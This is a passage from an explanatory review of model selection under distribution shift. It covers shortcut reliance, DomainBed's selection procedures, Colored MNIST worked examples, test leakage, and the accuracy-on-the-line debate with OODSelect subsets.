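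To measure reliance, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those a shortcut could solve and those it could not, and calculated the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of models, 0 if they agree on half of the pairs and −1 if they agree on none. The accuracy range below is the share of answers that exactly matched the reference.

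| Dataset used to rank models by accuracy | Range of accuracy over the ten models | Agreement with the ranking by shortcut use |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 81–89% | 0.70 |
| TriviaQA | 37–48% | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 21–42% | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 38–47% | 0.75 |
| SearchQA | 16–36% | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 44–68% | 0.09 |

(A second table in the paper gives 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA.) Of the 45 possible pairs of the ten models, accuracy on TriviaQA ordered about 41 the same way as shortcut use did. In-distribution accuracy matched on about 38 pairs, and accuracy on NaturalQuestions matched on about 25, which is close to chance. With so few models, the differences among the top four rows could be due to chance, but the gap between them and the last two rows is much larger.

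The size of the shift does not explain the gap. Measured by accuracy, SearchQA is the furthest from SQuAD and NaturalQuestions is among the nearest, yet both were poor guides. TriviaQA lies between them and was the best guide. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the format of the texts is responsible. SearchQA's texts contain markers between sections and NaturalQuestions' texts contain references, so accuracy on these datasets may depend mostly on how well a model handles this formatting.

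Disagreement at the top of a ranking matters most when choosing a single model. T5-Large ranked first on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, but its accuracy dropped by an average of 4.65% on questions that the shortcuts could not solve, compared with 3.61% for ELECTRA-Large, which had the smallest average drop.

The averages also hide differences between shortcuts. Accuracy on TriviaQA agreed well with low reliance on closeness to question words (0.78), but only weakly with low reliance on answer length (0.29). On NaturalQuestions, the figure for answer length was −0.47, so more accurate models tended to rely on it more.

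One reason may be that the datasets share shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues trained the same model, RoBERTa-Large, on each dataset in turn and measured its reliance on SQuAD's shortcuts. The average drop was about 3% after training on SQuAD, NewsQA, AdversarialQA or NaturalQuestions, but 15% after TriviaQA and 16% after SearchQA. If a shortcut also works in the target, using it can raise accuracy there, as colour did on the unfamiliar angles. But shared shortcuts cannot be the whole explanation, because training on TriviaQA led to strong reliance on the shortcuts, yet TriviaQA was still the best dataset for detecting them.

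The agreement on TriviaQA may partly reflect general ability. The ten models range from BERT-Base to much stronger ones. A stronger model is likely to answer more questions correctly on a new dataset and also to lose less accuracy on questions without a shortcut, which may be harder in other ways. Comparing equally capable models that differ mainly in their shortcuts would be a stricter test, and closer to choosing between checkpoints that have nearly the same source accuracy.

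## Choosing a model with held-out source domains or with the target itself

Someone choosing a model for a new hospital can rarely measure which features the model uses. They have the source data and perhaps a few labelled examples from the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz described three ways to choose a model with such data, and complained that some earlier researchers never explained how they had picked their hyperparameters.

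### Three selection procedures

In pooled source validation, the researcher holds out part of each source domain and combines these parts into one validation set. The researcher then trains every candidate on the remaining source data and keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy. This method assumes that the target resembles the sources.

Leave-one-domain-out validation holds out one whole source domain at a time. With three sources, the researcher trains three networks for each hyperparameter setting, each on two of the sources, and tests each network on the source it wasn't trained on. The researcher then picks the setting with the highest average accuracy and uses it to train a final network on all three sources. The method assumes that the sources and target come from one population of domains, and that the aim is high average accuracy over that population.

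Target-domain selection uses labelled examples from the target and keeps the candidate with the highest accuracy on them.

The Colored MNIST formula shows which model each procedure selects. Suppose colour is wrong on 10% of images in one source and 20% in the other ($e=0.1$ and $e=0.2$), both below the crossover shift of 0.25. The candidates differ only in $r$, the share of images on which they follow colour instead of shape.

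| What the researcher maximises | Accuracy | Shape-only model | Colour-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled source accuracy | $0.75 + 0.10r$ | 75% | 85% |
| Average accuracy on held-out sources | $0.75 + 0.10r$ | 75% | 85% |
| Lowest accuracy on held-out sources | $0.75 + 0.05r$ | 75% | 80% |
| Accuracy on a target with $e=0.2$ | $0.75 + 0.05r$ | 75% | 80% |
| Accuracy on a target with $e=0.9$ | $0.75 - 0.65r$ | 75% | 10% |

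The first two rows are identical because accuracy is linear in $e$. Holding out a domain changes the ranking only if training without that domain changes how a network uses colour. Maximising the lowest held-out accuracy also favours colour, since colour beats shape in both sources. If both sources were above the crossover, for instance at $e=0.3$ and $e=0.4$, every source-based criterion would favour shape. Target-domain selection depends only on which side of the crossover the target is on.

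### DomainBed

In July 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a testbed for comparing domain generalisation methods under the same conditions. The first version covered nine methods, seven image datasets and all three selection procedures. Each domain served as the target in turn, with 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and target. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. They limited target-domain selection to one query per setting and used only the final checkpoint of each run.

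| Average over seven datasets | ERM | IRM | Best of the nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled source validation | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% (MMD) |
| Target-domain selection | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% (MMD) |

No method beat ERM by more than one percentage point under any selection procedure. ERM also outperformed the best previously published averages on four standard datasets. The researchers attributed this to a larger network, strong data augmentation, careful tuning and, on rotated digits, more training data, and said other methods might improve with the same changes. Because they measured only accuracy, a tie between ERM and an invariance-based method does not show whether the two used the same features.

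Colored MNIST was the one dataset in the collection where the relation between an image feature and the label changed by design. The results for each target show much more than the average does:

| Procedure | Method | Target $e=0.1$ | Target $e=0.2$ | Target $e=0.9$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled source validation | ERM | 72.7% | 73.2% | 10.0% | 52.0% |
| | IRM | 72.0% | 73.2% | 10.1% | 51.8% |
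| Leave-one-domain-out validation | ERM | 46.0% | 46.6% | 10.0% | 34.2% |
| | IRM | 49.3% | 49.5% | 10.0% | 36.3% |
| Target-domain selection | ERM | 72.3% | 73.1% | 30.0% | 58.5% |
| | IRM | 72.7% | 72.8% | 65.2% | 70.2% |

Under pooled validation, ERM came close to the 75% ceiling on the first two targets because the reversed domain was one of its sources. Pooling $e=0.2$ with $e=0.9$ makes colour right on 45% of images, and pooling $e=0.1$ with $e=0.9$ makes it right on exactly half. Colour is therefore nearly useless to ERM, which has to rely on digit shape. When $e=0.9$ is the target, colour predicts the label well in both sources, and both methods scored about 10%, like the colour-only model. An average of 52% thus combines two targets whose sources offered no useful shortcut with one whose sources did.

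Leave-one-domain-out validation did much worse on the first two targets, probably because it left each network only one domain to train on. A network trained only on $e=0.2$ does best by following colour, which makes it right on only 10% of images at $e=0.9$. A network trained only on $e=0.9$ learns the reversed colours and is right on 20% of images at $e=0.2$. These scores average 15%, while a network that has learned nothing averages 50%, so the procedure would favour settings under which a network hardly learns. The chosen networks scored between 46% and 50%, which fits this explanation, although Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not test it.

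Selection using labels from the reversed target gave an IRM network with 65.2% accuracy and an ERM network with 30.0%. By the formula, these scores correspond to following colour on 15% and 69% of images, respectively. IRM's hyperparameter search had produced a network that mostly ignored colour, but neither source-based procedure selected it.

Colored MNIST also accounts for IRM's small overall lead over ERM under target-domain selection. On the other six datasets, IRM was 1.8 points behind on average. Because IRM was far better on the reversed colours and slightly worse nearly everywhere else, the seven-dataset average might well make the two methods look interchangeable.

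### When every held-out domain favours ERM

One model can win on every held-out domain even when another does better on a domain that wasn't available for testing. In the Colored MNIST experiment by Ye and colleagues, ERM beat IRM on all three held-out domains but lost to it on the worst possible domain, which they could identify because they knew how the data were made. Choosing by the average score, the lowest score or a majority of the three comparisons would have led to ERM.

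An invented set of three domains shows how large the disagreement can be. One model follows colour on 90% of images and the other on 20%:

| Domain | Follows colour on 90% | Follows colour on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $e=0.05$ | 93.0% | 79.0% |
| $e=0.10$ | 88.5% | 78.0% |
| $e=0.15$ | 84.0% | 77.0% |
| Average of the three | 88.5% | 78.0% |
| Worst possible domain, $e=1$ | 7.5% | 60.0% |

The first model is 10.5 points more accurate on the available domains but 52.5 points less accurate on the worst domain. Ye and colleagues conclude that held-out accuracy is a biased estimate of worst-domain accuracy unless the available domains cover nearly all possible domains, and that the two can even be negatively correlated. They propose using accuracy alongside an index based on influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one domain were given more weight.

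Source validation does not always mislead. The same paper compares ERM, IRM, Mixup (which trains on blends of examples) and group DRO (which gives more weight to domains with larger errors). It tests them on VLCS, a benchmark of photographs from four collections, leaving out one collection at a time. In all four cases, the method with the highest pooled validation accuracy also had the highest worst-domain accuracy over the four collections. The top method's leads were smaller than the variation between runs, so this agreement could be partly luck. But IRM, run with default settings, came last by more than 20 points on both measures every time. Source validation is good at detecting a model that has failed to learn the task, which is much easier than telling two good models apart by their features.

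### Adding a source with the opposite correlation

The available domains can matter more than the rule for selecting a model with them. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, tested this by adding a fourth domain to Colored MNIST. Colour mismatched the label on 30% of images in one version, so the two were correlated in the same direction as in the first two domains, and on 80% in the other, which reversed the correlation. They held out each domain in turn and always selected models using the target domain, to keep poor hyperparameter choices from driving the results.

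TCRI is their own method. It learns one representation that should work in every domain and a second that may be specific to a domain, and penalises statistical dependence between the two among examples with the same label. The table gives worst-domain accuracy over the domains they held out:

| Method | Original three domains | With $e=0.3$ added | With $e=0.8$ added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 26.5% | 16.3% | 52.6% |
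| IRM | 51.0% | 43.8% | 51.6% |
| Group DRO | 26.0% | 36.4% | 69.7% |
| V-REx | 49.7% | 19.5% | 59.4% |
| TCRI | 56.4% | 49.9% | 62.2% |

ERM's results follow from how often colour is right across the pooled sources. When the reversed domain is the target and $e=0.3$ is among the sources, colour is right on 80% of source images and shape on 75%. ERM therefore gains from using colour, even though shape is the better cue within the added domain. With $e=0.8$ added instead, colour is right on only 63% of source images, so shape becomes the better cue overall. An ideal ERM network would then reach 75% on the reversed domain. The trained network reached 52.6%, so it still made some use of colour, recognised digit shapes poorly, or both.

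Group DRO improved in both versions, perhaps because it can put most of its weight on a single source. At $e=0.3$, colour predicts the label correctly for 70% of images and shape for 75%, so a method that concentrates on this domain can achieve higher accuracy there by using shape instead of colour. Colour is the better predictor under any weighting of the two original sources.

IRM's accuracy was steady but close to guessing, between 43% and 57% on every domain in both four-domain versions. Guessing has a worst-domain accuracy of about 50% in this task, which is higher than ERM's in the first two columns. A model chosen for its worst-domain accuracy should therefore also have to beat guessing by a clear margin in the ordinary domains.

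The same problem affects a source-based alternative in the paper. Salaudeen and Koyejo argue that validation accuracy favours ERM, even when measured on an unseen domain other than the target. They instead chose the TCRI model whose two representations depended least on each other in held-out source data. On the original three domains, this model scored 54.7%, 60.1% and 53.0%, while ERM scored 71.8%, 72.8% and 10.0%. They take TCRI's small spread as evidence that it used information that holds in every domain. But a network that had learned very little would also have a small spread, and TCRI's scores are only 3 to 10 points above guessing.

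### Test information in the choice

Target-domain selection found the IRM network that source validation missed, but domain generalisation assumes that nobody has data from the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore rejected it as a benchmarking method. They pointed out that anyone with unrestricted access to labelled target data could train on it. Comparing a method tuned on the target with a baseline tuned on the sources is also unfair, because the difference may come from the tuning. Their limit of 20 queries was one way to restrict access. They also suggested adding random noise to each reported accuracy, a technique from privacy research.

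Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, argue that test information can leak even when a paper reports selecting its model on source data. Researchers can limit the hyperparameter search beforehand to values that did well on the target, and the later search then appears to use only source data. The usual protocol makes this easier because it allows different hyperparameters for each target.

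Their remedy is to test each trained model on several target domains, since one setting is harder to fit to all of them. To measure the effect, they compared target-domain selection with pooled source validation on DomainNet, which has images in six styles, and NICO++, which groups photographs by setting. The table gives the gain in average target accuracy, in percentage points:

| Target domains | Separate choice for each target | One choice for all three |
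|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 | 0.10 |

Requiring a single choice removed between 35% and 79% of the gain. A single choice makes comparisons between methods fairer, but it exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails in enough of the test domains. In Colored MNIST, a single choice for targets with $e=0.1$, 0.15 and 0.2 would still be the colour-only model. Replacing $e=0.15$ with $e=0.9$ would change the choice to shape, because colour would then be wrong on 40% of images on average.

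Pretraining is a second source of leakage. Most benchmark networks start from weights trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and some target domains also consist of photographs. Yu and colleagues compared fine-tuning a whole ResNet-50 on the source domains with training only its last layer, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged. On Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in four styles, training only the last layer gave higher average target accuracy (67.9% against 65.5%). On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the two methods were about equally accurate on photographs, but fine-tuning was much more accurate on sketches (77.1% against 45.9%).

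The researchers infer that much of the accuracy on photograph-like targets comes from ImageNet rather than from training on the source domains. Fine-tuning may also damage useful pretrained features, as it seems to have done with CLIP, which would produce a similar pattern. Either way, target accuracy is a poor measure of what a training method contributed. When they switched to MoCo-v2, which pretrains on images without labels, fine-tuning scored higher on Office-Home, 57.3% to 43.4%. They recommend comparing methods with this kind of pretraining or none at all, though they acknowledge that training from scratch is far from normal practice.

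The leakage objection is about comparing methods fairly. A hospital with a few hundred labelled scans of its own has good reason to use them to choose a model, provided it does not present the result as accuracy on an unseen domain.

### A rule fixed before the test

DomainBed found that leave-one-domain-out validation leads to worse choices on average than pooled validation, even though it imitates deployment more closely. However, about 2.5 points of the 3.2-point gap for ERM come from Colored MNIST. In 2026, Zaveri tested whether adding held-out source domains to pooled validation improves on pooled validation alone.

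A preliminary study scored each hyperparameter setting by averaging its mean and minimum accuracy across held-out source domains. Compared with pooled validation under the same search method, this changed target accuracy by −0.12 points on PACS (95% interval −1.03 to 0.83) and by −0.34 points on a set of product reviews (−0.65 to −0.05). All accuracies are balanced, meaning that every class counts equally.

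The main study used one pool of 64 settings for each task, where a task is one target domain with the remaining domains as sources. Zaveri first measured how all 64 settings performed on every target in VLCS and Office-Home, then used the results to design a selection rule. The rule keeps the 16 settings with the highest pooled validation accuracy and picks the one whose accuracy across held-out sources has the highest mean minus standard deviation.

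A rule designed by looking at target results needs new targets for a fair test, so Zaveri fixed the rule before training any models on two further datasets: TerraIncognita, which has images from four camera-trap locations, and SVIRO, which has images of the back seats of ten car models. The model chosen by the rule was more accurate than the one chosen by pooled validation on five of these 14 targets and less accurate on nine.

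The average gain was 0.097 percentage points when the two datasets were weighted equally, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to 0.960. The gain averaged 0.444 on TerraIncognita and −0.251 on SVIRO, so the overall average becomes negative, about −0.05, if the 14 targets are weighted equally instead. The losses on nine of the 14 targets are not strong evidence against the rule, since a fair coin tossed 14 times gives five or fewer heads about 21% of the time.

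The result does not prove that the two rules are equally good. To show equivalence, Zaveri would have had to decide in advance how large a difference would be negligible and then show that the interval fell within that margin. The study was not designed to do this, and the interval allows a gain or loss of more than half a point.

On the source data, all 14 of the rule's choices had a better mean-minus-deviation score than pooled validation's choices, as intended, but only five did better on the target. One possible reason is that each network in leave-one-domain-out validation trains on fewer sources than the final model, two instead of three on TerraIncognita. Noise may also be a reason, because when Zaveri retrained the chosen settings with five random seeds, the winner changed from seed to seed on 11 of the 14 targets.

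The development data also suggest that a criterion can rank a whole pool of settings well and still pick the wrong one, because selection depends only on the top of the ranking. On Office-Home, average accuracy on held-out sources ranked the 64 settings almost exactly as target accuracy did, with a rank correlation of 0.98, against 0.94 for pooled validation. On VLCS, pooled validation had the higher correlation, at 0.81 against 0.67 for held-out sources. Over both datasets, the setting with the highest pooled accuracy fell 0.9 points short of the best available one, and the setting with the highest average on held-out sources fell 2.1 points short.

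Zaveri measured accuracy and not feature use, so the small average difference says nothing about whether the rule finds more stable models.

### What each choice supports

Pooled source validation can guide model choice when features relate to labels in the target much as they do in the sources. Leave-one-domain-out validation can guide it when the target differs from the sources about as much as they differ from one another, provided enough sources remain for training after one is held out. Labelled target data, if available, can guide the choice for that target, subject to ordinary sampling error. The chosen model may not suit another target. For example, the model trained on hospital records from the South had learned to associate a shortcut with the opposite outcome.

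Choosing a model by its worst-case performance requires a list of the domains where it must work, and either labelled data from each domain or knowledge of how the domains arise. Maximising the lowest held-out accuracy protects against poor performance only in the listed domains, which may be enough for a hospital chain with 12 known sites.

Supporting a claim about features also requires knowing what changed in the held-out domain and how well a stable-only model would do there. Both are known for Colored MNIST. Under the formula, complete reliance on colour lowers accuracy by 65 points at $e=0.9$, so a network that scores 65.2%, which is 9.8 points below the ceiling, follows colour on at most about 15% of images. At $e=0.2$, complete reliance raises accuracy by only 5 points, and slightly poor digit recognition could cancel that gain. On TerraIncognita, the animals, lighting and camera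 angle can change along with the background, and nobody knows what a stable-only model would score. Even a clear win for one selection rule there would not have shown which features the winning model used.

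## Whether standard benchmarks contain shifts that expose spurious features

When no stable-only score is available for comparison, researchers look for indirect signs that a target domain exposes spurious features. One sign is that, across many models, target accuracy falls as source accuracy rises. This should happen if a feature improves accuracy on the sources but hurts it on the target, because models that rely on it more would do better on the sources and worse on the target. On most benchmarks, however, the two accuracies rise together.

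### Accuracy on the line

To compare the two accuracies, researchers train many models on the same sources and plot each model's in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and its target accuracy on the vertical axis. Before plotting, they usually apply the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, to both accuracies. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, so an improvement from 84.1% to 97.7% covers as much of the axis as one from 50% to 84.1%. They then fit a straight line and calculate the Pearson correlation $r$, which is 1 if all the points lie on a rising line and −1 if they lie on a falling one.

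Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, give a formal version, which they take from earlier work. For some slope $k$ and a small tolerance $\epsilon$,

$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{source}}(f)) - k\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{target}}(f))\big| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every model } f.$$

Accuracy on the line is the case where $k$ is positive. The phrase "for every model" matters because a plot contains only the models that somebody trained.

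The name comes from *Accuracy on the Line*, a 2021 paper by Miller, Taori and colleagues. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes its main finding as an almost systematic linear relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, once both are transformed. Miller and colleagues concluded from it that developers could "focus on a single metric". Many researchers also took the pattern as evidence that spurious features do little harm in practice, since a harmful one should have pulled the points off the line. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's finding that no method clearly beat ERM seemed consistent with this view.

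Teney and colleagues credit Mania and Sra with another explanation for the same pattern. A line appears if inputs are about as likely in the target as in the sources, and if a more accurate model rarely misses an example that a less accurate one gets right. On this account, the line appears because the shifts in the benchmarks are mild, and spurious features could still do harm elsewhere.

### Inverse correlations and how to miss them

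A large 2022 study by Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues found a clear linear relationship between source and target accuracy on only some datasets, but it reported no case where target accuracy fell as source accuracy rose. Teney and colleagues suspected that the choice of models had hidden such cases, and tested this on Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumours in tissue images from several hospitals.

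They began with ten copies of DenseNet-121, an image classifier, that differed in their pretraining seed. They froze everything except the final layer and retrained that layer from scratch for between one and ten passes through the data, with ten seeds for each. This gave 1,000 ERM models. They then repeated the retraining with a method that produces 24 different final layers at a time, for 24,000 more models. The method minimises

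$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h), \qquad h=\Phi(x),$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the classification loss, $\Phi(x)$ is the frozen representation of image $x$ and $g_i$ is the $i$-th final layer. Each gradient shows which parts of the representation that layer responds to. Two layers that respond to the same parts have a large product, so the penalty pushes them towards different features.

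For nearly every pretrained network, the ERM models with higher source accuracy had lower accuracy at the new hospital. The effect was small, and the ERM models from one network spanned only about two percentage points on each measure. The more varied models covered a much wider range and showed clearly that accuracy at the new hospital first rose with source accuracy and then fell.

Teney and colleagues also made the trade-off disappear by keeping only the ERM models trained for ten passes and putting all ten pretrained networks in one plot. The points then formed a vertical line, with similar source accuracies and widely scattered target accuracies, as Wenzel and colleagues had found. Differences between the pretrained networks hid the trade-off within each one. Using many architectures does not necessarily help, because different architectures often learn similar features.

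They found inverse correlations on four of five further datasets, this time with standard training methods and a record of every pass through the data:

- On WildTime-arXiv, where a language model sorts paper abstracts into 172 categories and the target comes from a different period, there was a clear trade-off both within and between training methods.
- On Waterbirds, which pastes birds onto land or water backgrounds, source accuracy traded off against accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background.
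- On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the trade-off was clear when they fine-tuned the whole language model and minimal when they trained only the last layer.
- On yearbook portraits from different periods, the correlation was mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models.

The exception was a set of hospital records, where source and target accuracy mostly rose together.

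These results refute the claim that inverse correlations never occur on real data, but Teney and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how common such correlations are. They also measured only accuracy, which doesn't show what causes a trade-off. On WildTime-arXiv, for example, several of the methods rebalance the categories or adjust for changes in their frequency. Some of the trade-off could therefore come from papers in one field becoming more common, with no change in how any word relates to any category. An inverse correlation also doesn't make a trade-off unavoidable. Other researchers' best models for Camelyon17, which build in knowledge about the task, beat all the models in this study on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

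Model selection goes wrong when researchers discard candidates too early. A researcher who keeps only the models with the highest source accuracy cannot discover that some models with lower source accuracy did better on the target.

Teney and colleagues suggest that the pattern depends on the size of the shift. Mild shifts give a rising line, larger ones give scattered or falling points, and under the most severe, every model has low target accuracy. They call this ordering informal and propose refining it with the two kinds of shift that *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes. In a diversity shift, the target contains kinds of input that the sources lack. In a correlation shift, the relation between a feature and the label changes. The coloured digits at unseen angles had a diversity shift without a correlation shift, and accuracy on them did not show which networks relied on colour.

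### The condition a target must meet

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is a reason to doubt the benchmark, not evidence that spurious features are harmless, as is usually inferred. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that this correlation disappears when the conditions hold. They call a benchmark misspecified if it is meant to test for this reliance but lacks the required shift.

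An earlier workshop paper on the same question, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), states the condition in words: the non-causal correlations must reverse in the target, or their signal-to-noise ratio must fall far enough.

How far is far enough? A small example, with figures calculated for the purpose, gives an idea. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The stable feature equals $y$ plus normal noise of variance 1 in every domain. The spurious feature equals $cy$ plus independent noise of the same size, with $c=1$ in the sources and some other value in the target. A model adds the stable feature to $w$ times the spurious one and predicts the sign of the total. Its accuracy is

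$$\text{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1+cw}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is now the cumulative normal distribution. The best choice for the sources is $w=1$.

| Weight on the spurious feature | Sources, $c=1$ | Target, $c=0.8$ | Target, $c=0.4$ | Target, $c=0$ | Target, $c=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (stable only) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 89.5% | 85.8% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
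| 1 (best on the sources) | 92.1% | 89.8% | 83.9% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

At $c=0.8$ the models rank in the same order on the target as on the sources, so they show accuracy on the line even though two of them use a feature whose relation to the label has changed. At $c=0$ and $c=-1$ the order is reversed. The model with the highest source accuracy falls behind the stable-only model once $c$ drops below $\sqrt2-1$, or about 0.41, so the correlation can lose more than half its strength without the shift exposing the spurious feature. A model with $w=0.5$ stays ahead of the stable-only model until $c$ drops below about 0.24, so the crossover depends on the model as well as the target, as it does with the slab networks.

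The example also shows that source and target accuracy can follow a strong line even when the target contains a harmful shift, if the candidates are too alike. Suppose every candidate uses the spurious feature with $w=1$, but some networks have more random noise in their scores. With noise of variance 0, 2 and 6, their accuracies are 92.1%, 84.1% and 76.0% on the sources, and 76.0%, 69.1% and 63.8% on a target with $c=0$. After the probit transformation these points lie exactly on a rising line, yet a noise-free stable-only model would score 84.1% on that target, higher than any of them. The target exposes the spurious feature, but the line doesn't reveal this because the candidates all use the feature in the same way. The formal definition avoids this problem because it covers every possible model, including the stable-only one. A plot of trained networks may not include such a model, so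 a strong line alone doesn't show that the target lacks a harmful shift.

### Which benchmarks meet it

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article based on interviews with two of the researchers, the datasets came from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts that includes Camelyon17 and CivilComments. The researchers found only a few suitable datasets. For future ones, they recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which changes who goes to hospital and why, so earlier associations may weaken or reverse.

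Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report correlations for seven standard targets, using 710 to 4,200 trained models per dataset. The correlations range from 0.80 to 0.99, so none of these targets would pass as a whole. Colored MNIST would pass when the reversed domain is the target.

For Camelyon17, these results seem to contradict those of Teney and colleagues, who found inverse patterns on the same dataset. Across 944 models, the correlation is 0.99 with one hospital as the target and 0.80 with another. The choice of models probably explains much of the difference. The 944 models range from small old networks to large recent ones, so differences in general ability dominate the plot, as in the example with added noise. Teney and colleagues compared final layers on top of a single network, which vary much less in ability. Choosing between checkpoints of one network is closer to their comparison,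 so a correlation of 0.99 over hundreds of very different models offers little reassurance there.

According to Stanford HAI, the audit recommends that researchers prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line, avoid averaging results across datasets, and consider other selection criteria when an evaluation does not reflect the intended use. Discarding every benchmark with strong accuracy on the line would go too far for someone who only wants accuracy, because the model may be used on data without a harmful shift.

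### Failures hidden in the average

A spurious feature can predict well across a target as a whole and still mislead in many cases within it. Stanford HAI describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the images with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on tubes would do well at any hospital that treats patients the same way, but it would miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. If those patients are a small share of the target, missing them barely lowers overall accuracy.

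Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed a method called OODSelect to search for such cases without knowing what the spurious feature is. They first record which target examples each model classifies correctly. They then choose a subset of $S$ examples on which target accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with source accuracy. Trying every subset is impossible, so they give each example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and use gradient descent to minimise

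$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{source}},\ \text{acc}_{\text{target}}^{\,s}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2,$$

where both accuracies are probit-transformed and the second term keeps the subset near the chosen size. They count a correlation of −0.3 or below as an inverse line. The table shows the largest subset they report for each target. The percentages follow from the numbers of examples, and the last column gives the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models and is less sensitive to outliers.

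| Target | Correlation over the whole target | Size of subset | Correlation in the subset | Rank correlation in the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from one hospital system | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, LabelMe photographs | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
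| TerraIncognita, location 46 | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

(A figure in the paper gives −0.60 for the chest X-ray subset.) The evidence is strongest for CivilComments, where almost half of the comments show a steep inverse relation on both measures. It is weak for PACS and hospital 5 of Camelyon17, where the rank correlation is positive. A few unusual models may explain the negative Pearson correlation in both cases, although the paper concludes that outliers do not change its findings.

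### Guarding against chance

A search through thousands of examples for a negative correlation could succeed by luck. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore used 60% of the models to choose the examples, 20% to tune the search and 20% to calculate the reported correlations. A subset that gave a negative correlation only by chance in the first group of models should not give one in the last. When they repeated the chest X-ray test with different families of architecture in the two groups, the correlation changed in strength but the conclusion held.

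For comparison, random subsets with at least a few thousand examples had correlations about as high as those of the whole target. The researchers also chose subsets of different sizes independently, and these overlapped more than random subsets would. For the X-rays, they checked that the search had not simply picked one class. Images labelled as having no finding made up 39% of the selected subset and 38% of the full target.

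These checks show that the result carries over to new models, but selection and the final test used the same images, so the checks don't show whether it carries over to new images. A hospital could not use the method to predict which future scans will cause problems unless it could also identify what the selected scans have in common.

The researchers could partly explain how the selected X-rays differed from the full target because they had information about the patients. A category of lung-lining conditions appeared in 68% of the selected subset and 61% of the full target, and the mix of patients by sex and race also differed. In TerraIncognita, the selected images tended to show partly hidden animals or to come from infrared cameras, whereas the excluded ones looked more like the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. AI models gave unreliable descriptions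 of the differences, such as "x-ray or radiographic" for the selected VLCS photographs, which show everyday objects.

A subset can show a strong negative correlation even if better models do worse on only a small part of it. Suppose that every model classifies 900 of 1,000 selected images correctly, and that accuracy on the other 100 falls from 60% for the weakest model to 40% for the strongest. Accuracy on the whole subset then falls from 96% to 94%, and a steady fall would give a correlation close to −1. The 77% figure for chest X-rays therefore does not mean that better models do worse on 77% of patients.

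Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also selected the target images furthest from the sources in CLIP's representation. These subsets often had positive correlations, sometimes higher than those of random subsets. For ten PACS sketches, the correlation was 0.52. This is further evidence that a target's distance from the sources is not enough to determine whether it will reveal the failure.

### Other ways to break the line

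A strong linear relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy does not prove that spurious features are harmless, and a break in that relation is not enough to show that models rely on them. *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) makes the second point by showing that noisy training labels can break the relation when the data also contain nuisance features, which carry no information about the label.

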